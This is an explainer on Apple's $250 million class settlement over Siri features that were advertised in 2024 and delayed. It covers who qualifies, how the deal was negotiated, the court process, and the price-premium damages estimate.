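# Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features: who is covered, what it pays and when

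## What did buyers accuse Apple of, and how does a class settlement work?

In the US class action *Landsheft v. Apple Inc.*, buyers say that Apple sold them iPhones by advertising functions of Siri, its voice assistant, that did not yet exist. Apple denies wrongdoing, but in May 2026 it agreed to pay $250 million to end the case. The deal covers people in the United States who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max or any model of iPhone 16 between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. They can file claims until 21 December 2026. The court has scheduled its final approval hearing for 24 February 2027, and nobody has received any money yet.

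The dispute is over the more personalized Siri features that Apple announced in June 2024 and postponed in March 2025. The court papers call these delayed features "Enhanced Siri." The case is separate from *Lopez v. Apple*, a $95 million settlement over allegations that Siri recorded private conversations without consent.

### What Apple showed and advertised

On 10 June 2024, Apple presented Apple Intelligence, a set of AI functions for the iPhone, iPad and Mac, at WWDC, its annual developer conference. Much of the software Apple presents there reaches its phones in the fall. A press release from the same day, Apple (2024), gives examples of what the new Siri would do. It would know the user's "personal context", so if asked when Mom's flight was landing, it would find the flight details on the phone, check them against live tracking and give an arrival time. It would have "onscreen awareness",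 so someone who received a friend's new address in a text message could tell Siri to add it to the friend's contact card. It would also act inside and across apps, such as by finding photos from Saturday's barbecue and sending them to someone. These tasks required Siri to search private data, work out what a loose phrase referred to and act on it.

The same release listed smaller changes to Siri, such as typing a request instead of speaking it, or asking how to schedule an email. Apple delivered those within months. "The new Siri" could therefore mean two different things in Apple's advertising, which led to some of the later dispute.

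Apple wrote that Apple Intelligence would arrive in a test version "this fall" and that some features would come "over the course of the next year", but it did not list which. Axios' *AI may have just had its iPhone moment* (2024), published the next day, still got the split about right, with writing tools, image generators and a somewhat better Siri due in the fall and the more personal abilities over the coming year. So the likely delay between phone and feature was public knowledge in June 2024, at least among people who read technology news. The lawsuit is about what ordinary buyers understood from the advertising that followed.

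The fullest account of that advertising is Clarkson Law Firm's *Second Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), which is partisan because the firm represents the buyers. Apple presented the iPhone 16 on 9 September 2024, took orders from 13 September and had the phones in shops a week later. It marketed the phone as the first iPhone "built for Apple Intelligence", and a section of its website on a "new era for Siri" pictured Siri reporting when a mother's flight would arrive. According to the complaint, Apple changed "coming this fall" to "available now" in its advertisements around 20 September. Apple did not release the first Apple Intelligence functions until 28 October, and they did not include the Delayed Siri features.

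The best-known advertisement was a television commercial with the actor Bella Ramsey. Ramsey sees a man approaching in a hallway, cannot recall his name, and asks Siri for the name of the person Ramsey met at a certain café a couple of months earlier. Siri immediately answers "Zac Wingate", and the words "More personal Siri" appear on the screen. Apple ran the commercial during baseball playoffs and football games, on YouTube and in cinemas.

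Small print at the bottom of the commercial gave fall 2024 as the date for Apple Intelligence and added that "some features and languages will be coming over the next year." The buyers argue that no reasonable viewer would take "some features" to include the one function the whole commercial was about. They have a point, since the small print did not identify which features would be late and the commercial showed this one working. But the small print did warn that some would be late, and a court would have had to decide how much weight to give that warning.

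The complaint also relies on a November 2024 Morgan Stanley survey, in which an upgraded Siri was the Apple Intelligence feature that most interested prospective iPhone buyers. The survey makes it plausible that the advertising affected sales, but does not show how much more anyone paid because of it.

### The postponement and the "available now" finding

On 7 March 2025 Apple announced the delay in a statement to John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball. TechRadar's *Apple officially delays the AI-infused Siri* has the full text. Apple cited Siri improvements it had already delivered, but said the more personalized functions would take "longer than we thought" and that it expected to roll them out "in the coming year". Reuters reported this as a delay until 2026. Gruber (2025) noted that the wording allowed for a release before the end of 2025, though he doubted it would happen.

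Some of the reasons came out a week later. *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (Willison, 2025) quotes a Bloomberg report on an internal meeting at which Robby Walker, a senior director for Siri, said that the technology worked only two-thirds to 80% of the time. If that is right, the complaint's repeated assertion that the feature "did not exist" is too strong for March 2025, when Apple had a version that failed too often to sell. No court has examined what Apple had in June 2024, when it first showed the functions. In a June 2025 interview that Clarkson Law Firm cites, Apple's software chief Craig Federighi said the company had been confident of delivering by December 2024, or by spring 2025 at the latest, before it abandoned the first design.

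Apple took the Ramsey commercial off YouTube within days of the announcement. The complaint dates the removal to 10 March, but an article cited in its footnotes reported it on 8 March. More than a year later, on 8 June 2026, Apple (2026) introduced "Siri AI", a new version with personal context and onscreen awareness.

Meanwhile, the National Advertising Division (NAD) had been examining Apple's website on its own initiative. NAD, a self-regulatory body of the US advertising industry and part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs, reviews advertisements and recommends changes, but it cannot fine companies or award money to customers. It published the result of the Apple inquiry on 22 April 2025, in BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025).

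Apple had put "Available Now" at the top of its Apple Intelligence page, without qualification, above descriptions of individual features. NAD concluded that a reader would reasonably take all of them to be available when the iPhone 16 went on sale. In fact, Apple released features such as Image Playground, Genmoji and the ChatGPT connection in stages between October 2024 and March 2025. NAD found that the footnotes and small print were not conspicuous enough or close enough to the claim to correct that impression. Apple disagreed but agreed to follow the recommendations. It had already removed the label in late March, according to Thurrott's *Apple Removes ‘Available Now’ Label From its Apple Intelligence Page*.

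The finding applies less clearly to Siri than the buyers' lawyers suggest. Apple told NAD during the inquiry that the Siri functions would be late, changed its promotional material and permanently withdrew the Ramsey video. BBB National Programs reported that NAD therefore "did not review these claims" and treated them as if it had recommended dropping them. However, the complaint quotes the full decision as saying that the description of Siri under "available now" also conveyed that the new Siri was available with the iPhone 16, "which it was not". Both accounts can be true if NAD made the remark in passing. But the complaint also says NAD found Apple's iPhone 16 marketing "false and misleading", which goes well beyond NAD's own summary.

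### The lawsuit

Peter Landsheft, a Californian, paid about $1,153 for an iPhone 16 Pro Max in October 2024. He sued Apple in federal court in San Jose on 19 March 2025, twelve days after the company announced the delay and a month before NAD published its decision. Axios' *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence* (2025) reports that he sought unspecified damages on behalf of everyone who had bought an iPhone or other device capable of running Apple Intelligence. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Exaggerated iPhone 16’s AI Features, Deception Suit Says* (2025) quotes his central charge that Apple "deceived millions of consumers into purchasing new phones they did not need".

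Landsheft and the buyers who joined him argue that they would not have bought the phone, or would have paid less for it, had they known that the advertised Siri was missing. This claim does not depend on the phones being defective. Lawyers call the extra amount that buyers paid for the missing feature a price premium.

Three California consumer statutes carried much of the original complaint:

- The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets a court order a company to stop them and to give back money it obtained through them.
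- The False Advertising Law forbids advertising statements that are untrue or misleading, if the seller knew or should have known that they were.
- The Consumers Legal Remedies Act lists specific deceptive practices in consumer sales, among them claiming that a product has characteristics it lacks, and allows consumers to sue for damages.

Landsheft added claims that do not rest on these statutes, including fraud, negligent misrepresentation, breach of contract and unjust enrichment.

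Seven similar suits followed, and the court combined them with his. Clarkson Law Firm's *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) lists them by plaintiff: Hopkins, Martin, Varbanovski, Accardi, Feldt, Robinson and Norman. In May 2025 the court put three law firms in joint charge: Clarkson Law Firm; Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy; and Kaplan Fox & Kilsheimer. On 21 July 2025 they filed a consolidated complaint. It ran to more than 200 pages, with 69 plaintiffs and 54 causes of action, according to Clarkson Law Firm's *Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

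Consumer protection in the United States is largely state law, and a judge might have refused to apply California's statutes to someone who bought a phone in Ohio. The lawyers therefore also brought claims under the consumer statutes of 37 other states and recruited plaintiffs from across the country. If a nationwide class failed, they could fall back on separate classes for individual states. By the time of the settlement, 65 named plaintiffs remained.

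Apple asked the court in September 2025 to dismiss the whole case, arguing that a delay to just two Siri features could not support such sweeping claims, according to MacRumors' *Apple Responds to U.S. Class Action Lawsuit Over Delayed Siri Features* (2025). The two sides reached a deal before the judge ruled. There has been no trial, and no court has decided whether Apple misled anyone. Under Clarkson Law Firm's settlement agreement, Apple admits nothing, and plaintiffs who speak publicly about what Apple did must make clear that they are describing allegations.

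*When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, says that consumer class actions like this one, over exaggerated AI claims or "AI-washing", are few, while regulatory actions and National Advertising Division (NAD) cases are numerous.

### How a class settlement works

In a class action, one person or a small group sues on behalf of many others with the same complaint. A buyer who overpaid for a phone by some tens of dollars would spend far more than that on a lawyer, so almost nobody would sue alone, and a company could keep the money even if it had broken the law. Class actions exist to make such cases worth bringing by combining millions of small losses.

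A federal judge must first certify the class under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The judge considers whether the group is too large for everyone to sue individually, whether its members share important questions of fact or law, whether the named plaintiffs' claims are typical, and whether those plaintiffs and their lawyers will adequately represent the other members. When the class seeks money, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones. In *Landsheft*, the judge had not certified any class for trial when the parties settled. The settlement class exists only for the deal, so Apple can accept it while still denying that the case was suitable for a class action.

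People who fit the definition of such a class belong to it automatically unless they act to leave, which is called opting out. One reason for this rule is that few people would bother to enroll for a small sum, so a class of volunteers would leave out most of the alleged harm. Another is that defendants settle to end the litigation, and Apple would have little reason to pay $250 million if millions of buyers could still sue. Because members are bound without having agreed, they are entitled to notice of the case and a chance to opt out. In this settlement, members still have to file a claim to receive any money.

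The $250 million is a common fund, meaning one fixed sum that pays for the notices to buyers, the administrator who processes claims, the lawyers, awards to the named plaintiffs, and the claimants. The fund is non-reversionary, so once the settlement is final, none of it returns to Apple, however few buyers file claims. In another common arrangement, the defendant pays each valid claim as it comes in and keeps the unclaimed money, so it benefits when fewer people claim. The amount each buyer gets from Apple's fund depends on how many others claim.

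A class settlement needs a judge's approval, which a private settlement normally doesn't, because most of the people whose rights it gives away took no part in the bargaining. Their lawyers negotiated for them, but a quick deal with a good fee may suit the lawyers and the defendant better than it suits the class, so the judge checks for that.

The judge reviews the settlement in two steps because class members cannot comment on a deal they have not heard of. At preliminary approval, the judge decides whether the terms are promising enough to justify notifying millions of people. Judge Noël Wise took that step on 17 July 2026, and Clarkson Law Firm lists the order among its case documents. Buyers then have time to claim, opt out or object. At final approval, the judge reviews the terms again in light of those responses. The settlement can bind the class only if the judge then finds it "fair,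 reasonable, and adequate", the standard in Rule 23.

Until then the settlement can still fail. If the court refuses approval and the parties cannot fix the terms, Clarkson Law Firm's agreement becomes void and the lawsuit resumes where it stood before the settlement. Apple gets back what it has paid in, minus the money already spent on administration.

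## How was the deal reached, and why did it appear a month before WWDC 2026?

Apple and the buyers' lawyers signed an agreement a little over six months after their first mediation session. They filed it on 5 May 2026, almost five weeks before WWDC, where Apple planned to show the new Siri. The court record suggests that a deadline determined the timing. The parties asked twice for more time and filed as the extra time was running out. The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m* suggested instead that the timing was no coincidence.

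### Three days of mediation

The fullest account of the negotiation is the *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), which Ryan Clarkson and the other lead lawyers for the buyers filed with the agreement. They wrote it to persuade the judge that the bargaining was genuine, so its praise for the process deserves some skepticism. But the mediation dates also appear in the agreement Apple signed.

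Talks began while the lawsuit was still running. Apple had asked the court on 25 September 2025 to dismiss the case, and the two sides exchanged briefs on that request until 3 December. Apple argued that the buyers had not shown they relied on its claims about Siri when they bought their phones. It also argued that it had delivered nearly two dozen AI features and had said from the start that features would arrive over time. A ruling could have ended the case or let it continue for years, so waiting for one was risky for both sides.

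Apple and the buyers hired Layn Phillips, a retired federal judge who works as a mediator. A mediator helps the two sides look for terms they can both accept, but cannot impose a result. Before the first session, the two sides exchanged written arguments and rebuttals, and the buyers' experts surveyed consumers to estimate how much money was at stake. The session, on 24 October 2025, lasted all day and ended without a deal.

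The second session, on 8 December, nearly ended the same way. The parties had moved closer on some issues but were deadlocked on others, and they reached an agreement in principle only late in the day. They spent the next nine days negotiating a term sheet, a short document setting out the deal's main terms. On 18 December they told Judge Wise that they had agreed in principle to settle the case nationwide, and asked to postpone the pending hearings and deadlines. The judge gave them until 18 March 2026 to file either a motion for preliminary approval or a progress report.

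### What the lawyers checked before signing

The term sheet provided for confirmatory discovery. In discovery, each side in a lawsuit must hand over documents and answer questions. Confirmatory discovery takes place after the lawyers have agreed on a deal in principle, so that they can check that the facts support it.

The buyers' lawyers sent Apple 68 requests for documents on 1 October 2025. Apple objected to many of them as too broad, too burdensome or irrelevant. It delivered its first batch on 3 December, five days before the agreement in principle, and sent more while the parties worked out the final terms. The lawyers eventually received 14,471 documents, totaling 38,315 pages plus videos and spreadsheets. According to the motion, these included technical and marketing files and internal communications about the development and timing of the Delayed Siri features.

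Apple also answered two sets of written questions on the same subject. The answers were "verified", meaning that someone at Apple confirmed them under oath. After the third mediation session, in March 2026, the buyers' lawyers interviewed an Apple employee to clear up remaining questions. The motion's introduction mentions "sworn testimony" from Apple personnel, but its detailed list of the discovery includes no deposition, the usual form of questioning under oath before a trial. The phrase may refer to the written answers, and it is not clear whether the employee spoke under oath.

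The buyers' lawyers obtained internal Apple communications, but the public has not seen them and no witness has had to explain them in court. The Next Web was therefore only partly right when it wrote that, by settling, Apple avoided a trial in which discovery would have brought out internal communications about what its executives knew.

The order of events weakens this evidence a little. Apple had barely begun its formal document production when the parties reached their agreement in principle, so the lawyers probably read most of the material afterwards. Confirmatory discovery can expose a bad bargain, but lawyers who have already agreed to settle have less reason to look for one. Before the agreement, though, they did have the documents and information Apple supplied for the first mediation session.

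Courts in California look harder at settlements that come before a judge has certified a class, because the lawyers then have less leverage. The federal appeals court for the region, the Ninth Circuit, has named three warning signs of collusion:

- The lawyers receive a disproportionate share of the money.
- The defendant agrees not to contest their fee.
- Any part of the fee that the judge refuses to award goes back to the defendant instead of the class.

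The buyers' lawyers say their deal has none of these. They are right about the last one, because under the agreement no money returns to Apple once the settlement is final. The judge has not yet decided the fee.

In its *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the negotiations were "serious, informed, non-collusive" and at arm's length. The parties had attached a draft order to their agreement, so they may well have written this wording. Judge Wise adopted it after a hearing, but the finding is preliminary.

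### Why the papers came in May

On 13 March 2026, five days before the deadline, the parties jointly asked for five more weeks because they had not resolved all their disputes about the settlement. On 23 March they went back to Phillips for a third full day to settle the remaining ones, and they sent him further legal arguments in the week of 6 April. The motion does not describe these disputes, and the agreement keeps the parties' settlement communications confidential.

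On 16 April they asked for another two weeks, this time to finish the agreement and its exhibits and collect signatures. Clarkson Law Firm's copy of the agreement is 153 pages long with attachments, and dozens of named plaintiffs are parties to it.

The original deadline for the motion was 18 March. It was extended by five weeks to 22 April, then by two more to 6 May. The parties signed the settlement and filed the motion on 5 May. If they had met the original deadline, the terms would have become public in March, nearly twelve weeks before WWDC.

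The Next Web, by contrast, wrote that the settlement was timed, "deliberately or otherwise", to close the dispute about five weeks before Apple had to deliver the features or delay them again. It also said that the court had scheduled a final approval hearing for 17 June, nine days after Apple's keynote, and that this was "by every account, not coincidental". The article cites no source for that claim. It also misidentifies the hearing, since 17 June was the date the buyers' lawyers had put on their motion for preliminary approval. The court heard that motion on 8 July.

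Other coverage does not support the theory. The Reuters report *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (Nellis, 2026) mentions that Apple would present the new Siri the following month but does not connect the two events. Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy (2026), one of the three lead law firms, announced the filing the same day without mentioning the conference. Apple joined both requests for more time, but that does not show that it wanted a particular date. The court's timetable is enough to explain the May filing, and none of these sources offers evidence of another motive.

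Apple said it had settled "to stay focused on doing what we do best", in a statement that AppleInsider (2026) printed in full. Apple said it had already released "dozens" of Apple Intelligence features (more than 20, according to the agreement), including Live Translation, Writing Tools and Genmoji. It described the lawsuit as being about the availability of "two additional features", which it did not name. The Next Web paraphrased Apple as saying the claims had no merit, but Apple does not say this in the printed statement. In the agreement, both sides say they settled to avoid "further costs of litigation".

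### What Apple showed in June and released in September

Apple presented the new assistant, Siri AI, on 8 June 2026. It included all three abilities Apple had promised two years earlier, and Apple's examples closely resembled the old ones. With personal context, Siri could find a hotel confirmation number in an old email or a restaurant that a friend had recommended in a message. With onscreen awareness, someone reading a text about a potluck could discuss with Siri what to bring and then add a recipe to the Notes app. Siri could also act across apps, for example by editing a set of photos and sharing them.

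Apple added many features it had not promised in 2024, including answers drawn from the web, a separate Siri app that keeps past conversations, and a Siri mode in the camera. It had also completely rebuilt the assistant. According to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026), Apple used Google's Gemini models in training the system.

Developers could test Siri AI from the day of the presentation. Apple released it to the public on 14 September 2026 with iOS 27, that year's version of the iPhone's operating system, and announced the same day that Siri AI "is here". MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026) reported that week that users who had installed iOS 27 still had to join a waitlist before they could use the new Siri. Apple had also planned to start with devices set to English, and it added more languages on 26 October. On 6 November, Chawake (2026) reported in *iPhone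 users no longer have to wait in line for Siri AI* that Apple had dropped the waitlist.

Every eligible device can run Siri AI, according to Apple's release notes, reprinted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27*. Eligible phones lack the more expressive voices and the most accurate dictation, which Apple reserved for the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro models and later phones, but neither was among the Delayed Siri features. Apple also withheld Siri AI from iPhones in the European Union and from China, which should matter little because the settlement class consists of US residents.

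Apple has now delivered the Siri functions it promised in June 2024. They arrived 27 months after the announcement and almost exactly two years after the iPhone 16 went on sale. The argument over the size of the settlement is partly about whether late delivery makes up for what buyers overpaid.

The settlement did not require Apple to release anything. The agreement records only that Apple "anticipates delivering" more Siri features in free software updates. Owners of eligible devices get the new Siri whether or not they file a claim.

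Journalists who tried Siri AI in June mostly agreed that the promised features now existed. After watching live demonstrations at Apple's headquarters, the reviewer for TechRadar (2026) wrote that Apple was "finally delivering on the promises it made at WWDC 2024". Cult of Mac (2026) tested the assistant against Apple's claims and called it "the real deal". Both reviewed test versions, so their reports are better evidence that the features exist than of how reliably they work on a two-year-old phone. Reliability was reportedly the problem with the version Apple postponed in March 2025.

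## Which iPhone buyers are in the class?

The settlement class covers people and companies that bought one of seven iPhone models in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. They must also reside in the United States and have bought the phone "for purposes other than resale". Apple and the buyers' lawyers wrote this definition, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California adopted it almost word for word in its July order.

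The class definition covers purchasers, though press reports often refer to iPhone "owners", including AARP's *How to Claim Up to $95 From Apple's $250 Million Settlement* (2026). Most of the doubtful cases involve people who own an eligible phone they didn't buy, or who bought one they no longer own.

### The conditions one by one

The seven eligible models are the iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, 16, 16e, 16 Plus, 16 Pro and 16 Pro Max. The iPhone 15 and 15 Plus are not eligible because they cannot run Apple Intelligence. In its June 2024 press release, Apple named the 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max as the only existing iPhones that would get it, so it had not promised the new Siri to buyers of the other two.

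The settlement does not cover iPads or Macs, although some of them also run Apple Intelligence and Peter Landsheft's original lawsuit included their buyers. The combined complaint of July 2025 covered only iPhone buyers, and the lawyers' motion for preliminary approval gives no reason for the change. A likely reason is that the advertising at the center of the case, including the Bella Ramsey commercial, was for iPhones. People who bought only an iPad or Mac get nothing from the fund, but the settlement does not bind them.

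Buyers must live in the United States and have bought the phone there. This excludes an Ohio resident who bought an iPhone 16 in Canada and a French tourist who bought one in New York. The definition uses the present tense, "reside", but doesn't specify the date on which a buyer must live in the country, so it is unclear whether someone who bought a phone in Texas in 2024 and has since moved abroad still qualifies. Claimants are asked for an address on the claim form but don't have to certify where they live. The agreement also doesn't define "United States", so a buyer in Puerto Rico would have to ask whether they qualify.

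The class period begins on 10 June 2024, the day Apple announced the delayed Siri features. Apple had been selling the iPhone 15 Pro since September 2023, but people who bought one before the announcement are excluded because Apple had not yet promised them the features. The iPhone 16e went on sale in late February 2025, so the class covers only its first weeks on the market. The agreement does not specify whether a phone ordered on 29 March and delivered in April counts, though most people would say they bought it the day they ordered it.

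The period ends on 29 March, 22 days after Apple announced the delay. Neither the agreement nor the motion explains why. Apple removed the "Available Now" label from its Apple Intelligence page at about that time, which may be the reason.

Buyers from those last three weeks are in the class even if they had read about the delay. To claim, however, every class member must confirm that they expected a Siri Apple Intelligence feature when they bought the phone and did not receive it. The class definition does not require that expectation, so someone who bought an iPhone 16 for its camera without thinking about Siri is a class member and will be bound by the settlement, but cannot truthfully sign the claim form. It is unclear whether someone who bought the phone knowing that the features were late can truthfully sign it.

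The resale condition excludes shops, phone carriers and dealers, as well as someone who bought ten phones at launch to sell at a profit. Without it, a store and its customer could both be in the class for the same phone. The condition depends on why the buyer bought the phone, so someone who used a phone for a year and then sold it still qualifies.

### Who is excluded

The definition excludes Apple, any entity in which it has a controlling interest, and its directors, officers and employees. It also excludes Apple's legal representatives, successors and assigns (those to whom Apple has transferred its rights). The judicial officers assigned to the case cannot be class members either, nor can their staff or immediate families.

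The agreement excludes Apple employees, with no exception for junior staff, so Apple Store workers cannot claim. Their spouses can, because the exclusion of family members applies only to the court. The agreement does not specify whether former employees are excluded if they worked for Apple when they bought the phone.

### How the class grew during the negotiations

The combined complaint of July 2025 covered only iPhone 16 models bought from 13 September 2024, the day Apple began taking orders for them. During the settlement talks, the two sides added the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max and moved the start date back to 10 June 2024. The earlier date affects only buyers of those two added models, because no other eligible phone was on sale before 13 September.

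Clarkson Law Firm calls the changes "minor" and says Apple had marketed the 15 Pro models as having the Delayed Siri features too. Under the agreement, the lawyers then filed a new complaint solely to make the class definition match the deal, and they added one plaintiff who had bought an iPhone 15 Pro Max.

The motion says the wider class "yielded additional value" for its members. That is clearly true for iPhone 15 Pro buyers, who otherwise would have received nothing. For iPhone 16 buyers, it depends on whether Apple put in more money because of the change, which the motion does not say. If Apple did not, they share the same $250 million with more people. Apple also benefits, because it settles with more possible plaintiffs.

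The case for the added buyers also looks somewhat weaker. Someone who bought an iPhone 15 Pro in July 2024 could have seen Apple's June presentation but not its autumn advertising campaign. Apple was still saying then that Apple Intelligence would arrive later.

### 36 million members, 37 million phones

The class has approximately 36 million members, according to Verita Global, the company that administers the settlement. Colin Weir, the economist the buyers' lawyers hired, estimates the number of eligible devices at 37,078,131. Clarkson Law Firm's motion uses both figures. IBTimes UK (2026) mixed them up when it wrote of "roughly 36 million devices".

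Payments depend more on the number of devices than on the number of class members, because the settlement pays per phone. The number of members is how many people and companies will be notified and will lose their right to sue unless they opt out.

The figures work out to only about 103 phones for every 100 members. That seems low for a class that includes parents who bought phones for a whole family and employers who bought them in bulk. The motion does not explain how Verita counted members, so the figure of 36 million is best treated as rough.

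### Some common cases

The official notice to buyers repeats the definition in answer to the question "Who is in the Settlement?" It directs anyone still unsure to the settlement website or to Verita, by phone or post. Some cases are still clear from the definition and the claim forms.

Someone who bought two eligible phones is one class member but can claim for both. The paper form for individuals covers one phone, so this buyer needs two forms. Online claims work the same way, according to Giacomazzo (2026) in the Complex article *Apple’s $250M Siri Settlement Could Pay iPhone Owners Up to $95*.

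A buyer who has since sold, lost or traded in the phone is still in the class, because the definition requires a purchase, not continued ownership. In May, before the claims process opened, MacRumors wrote in *Siri Lawsuit* (2026) that claimants were unlikely to need the phone. The claim form supports that reading, since it is for people who "owned" an eligible phone, and they can take the serial number from the original box or receipt.

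When a company buys phones for its staff, the company is the class member, not the employees who use them. Companies and other organizations have a separate claim form, and they can attach a list of phones instead of filing a form for each. An employee with authority to act for the company and personal knowledge of the purchase must sign the form. The documents do not address an employee who bought a phone and was reimbursed by the employer, but on a literal reading the employee is the purchaser.

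Gifts are less certain, because neither the agreement nor the notice mentions them. The definition favors the giver, because the giver bought the phone. The recipient would have to certify "I purchased my iPhone", which is untrue. But the giver has to certify having expected a Siri feature and not received it, which is an awkward claim to make about a phone meant for someone else. The giver may also need to ask for the serial number, since the Apple Account and phone number linked to the phone are probably the recipient's. The notice asks for information confirming "purchase and/or ownership", but this concerns proof and does not make a recipient a purchaser. The fund makes only one payment per phone, so the giver and recipient cannot both collect.

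Buying from a carrier such as Verizon or AT&T should not affect eligibility. The class definition does not require a purchase from Apple, and the claim form accepts a serial number, an Apple Account or a phone number in place of an Apple receipt. Someone paying in monthly installments has still bought the phone in the ordinary sense. Someone who leased a phone is less clearly covered, and the documents do not address leases.

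Second-hand phones are the hardest case because the definition does not say that the phone must have been new. Read literally, it includes someone who bought a used iPhone 15 Pro from a neighbor in January 2025. It may also include the neighbor, if the neighbor bought the phone after 10 June 2024. Only one payment is available for the phone, and the agreement has no rule for choosing between them. Under the lawsuit's theory, the first buyer has the stronger claim because they paid the price that Apple's advertising allegedly inflated, but the promised features may also have raised the price of the used phone.

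Verita decides such claims first. Lawyers for both sides then review its decisions, and any dispute they cannot resolve goes to the judge.

Buyers can be in the class without receiving a notice. MacRumors (2026) expected this in May, and the official notice invites claims from anyone who believes they are in the class. Receiving a notice also does not prove that someone qualifies. The email says only that the recipient "may be" a member, based on Apple's records. The postcard tells recipients that they are members, but Apple's records may not show, for example, that someone bought a phone to resell it.

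### The objection that some claims are worth more

On 19 May 2026, two weeks after the lawyers filed the settlement, five plaintiffs asked the judge not to approve it as written. They were Michael Accardi, Brian Beach, Sam Leone, Amanda Marrocco and Adam Ragsdale. Their law firm, Pomerantz LLP, sat on the executive committee of firms representing the buyers. None of the five is a party to the settlement agreement. Their absence and the addition of the iPhone 15 Pro Max buyer would explain why the number of plaintiffs fell from 69 to 65.

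Their main criticism, as quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, was that the settlement failed to distinguish between "the vastly differing values of the claims of different class members". They asked the judge to consider dividing the class into subclasses, which are groups within a class that have their own representatives, and often their own lawyers, to bargain for them. Subclasses could have led to different payments for different buyers, whereas the agreement sets the same presumptive $25 for every phone.

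Judge Noël Wise rejected the objection. She reasoned that the delayed Siri features had the same underlying value on every eligible device, and that the five had not raised the point or proposed subclasses in the complaint for the separate lawsuit they had filed before the court combined the cases. Mealey's *Judge Grants Preliminary OK To $250M Settlement For Apple’s Misleading AI Claims* (2026) summarized the rejected argument as a claim that some members were entitled to more damages.

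The order does not specify which buyers the five thought deserved more. Price is one possible basis for a distinction, and there the first reason is open to question. The feature may be equally useful on every phone, but the lawsuit is about how much extra people paid for it, and the buyers' own experts estimated that premium at 5.5% of the phone's price. That is about $33 on an iPhone 16e at its $599 list price, and about $63 on the iPhone 16 Pro Max that Landsheft bought for about $1,153. By that measure, a flat $25 returns about three-quarters of the first buyer's overpayment and two-fifths of the second's. But the difference in dollars is small, and separate representatives and lawyers for each group would have added expense and delay.

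State law is another possible basis, because consumer statutes differ in what they allow a buyer to recover. Judge Wise did not discuss this in her order. Clarkson Law Firm had cited the Ninth Circuit's 2020 decision in *Jabbari v. Farmer* to argue that a judge generally does not have to compare state laws before certifying a class for settlement.

The second reason is weaker as an answer to the objection. When the five wrote their complaint, there was no settlement or plan for dividing the money, but they already knew that the phones had different prices and that the buyers lived in different states.

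The ruling is preliminary. Before Judge Wise decides on final approval, class members who stay in the settlement, including the five, can still object to how it divides the money.

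## Is $250 million a fair amount for what buyers lost?

The buyers' own experts put the loss at up to about $2.26 billion, so the $250 million fund equals roughly 11% of what the class might have won at trial. That is modest compensation, but it is easier to defend as a settlement of a claim that could have failed, especially because Apple argued that delivering the Siri features late would erase the entire loss.

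### How the experts put a price on Siri

The buyers' lawyers based their estimate on the price premium, the extra amount buyers allegedly paid because of the Siri features Apple advertised. They did not base it on full refunds because the buyers still had working phones.

In a class action, the lawyers need a way to measure the loss for all the buyers at once. The US Supreme Court required this in *Comcast v. Behrend* in 2013, and said the measure must also fit the legal theory of the case. A price premium can meet both requirements. If the advertising raised the market price of the iPhone 16, everyone who bought one overpaid, including people who never saw the Bella Ramsey commercial. But nobody can observe what the same phones would have cost without the claims about Siri.

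Steven Gaskin, a survey expert the buyers' lawyers hired, used a choice-based conjoint survey to estimate what buyers lost. In this kind of survey, people repeatedly choose between products with different features and prices. The researcher works out what a feature is worth from what people give up to get it, rather than asking them directly.

Suppose 100 people choose between two phones that are identical except for Siri and the price. The phone with the basic Siri costs $800. These numbers are invented:

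| Extra price for the enhanced Siri | People who choose the enhanced Siri | People who choose the basic Siri |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 70 | 30 |
| $50 | 50 | 50 |
| $80 | 30 | 70 |

The group splits evenly at $50, so the enhanced Siri is worth about $50 to the typical person. Real surveys vary several features at once, so people may have to choose between a better Siri and a better camera. A statistical model then scores each feature. If the enhanced Siri adds one point to a phone's appeal and a $100 price increase subtracts two, the enhanced Siri is again worth $50.

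Gaskin compared an iPhone that "Includes Basic Siri" with one that "Includes an AI Enhanced Siri". According to Clarkson Law Firm, he found a premium of 5.5% of the phone's price. Colin Weir, the economist, then applied that percentage to Apple's sales data:

- At an average price of about $1,110, the premium was $61.06 per device.
- Across 37,078,131 eligible devices, it came to $2,264,064,781.
- The $250 million fund is about 11% of that total.

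Weir presented the total as the most the buyers could win on this theory. The calculation applies the same percentage to every phone, including an iPhone 15 Pro bought in June 2024, before Apple's autumn campaign, and an iPhone 16 bought after Apple announced the delay.

### How solid is the 5.5%?

Clarkson Law Firm's motion does not state how many people Gaskin surveyed, which other features he varied or how large the margin of error was. It refers the judge to Gaskin's declaration for those details, which matter because each percentage point of the premium adds about $412 million to the loss. At a 3% premium, the loss would be about $1.2 billion and the fund would cover 20% of it. At 8%, the fund would cover less than 8% of the loss.

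Apple improved Siri somewhat in October 2024, so buyers received something between the survey's "Basic Siri" and the assistant in the commercial. Unless the survey explained the difference, some people may have put a value on improvements that Apple delivered on time.

Researchers also disagree about whether conjoint surveys can produce reliable dollar amounts. Chao and Donovan (2021), in *Does Conjoint Analysis Reliably Value Patents?*, ran two such surveys to test the method and found serious problems. They considered it better at ranking features than at pricing a single one, and warned that researchers can manipulate the results. They were writing about patent cases, where courts also struggle to price one component of a complicated product.

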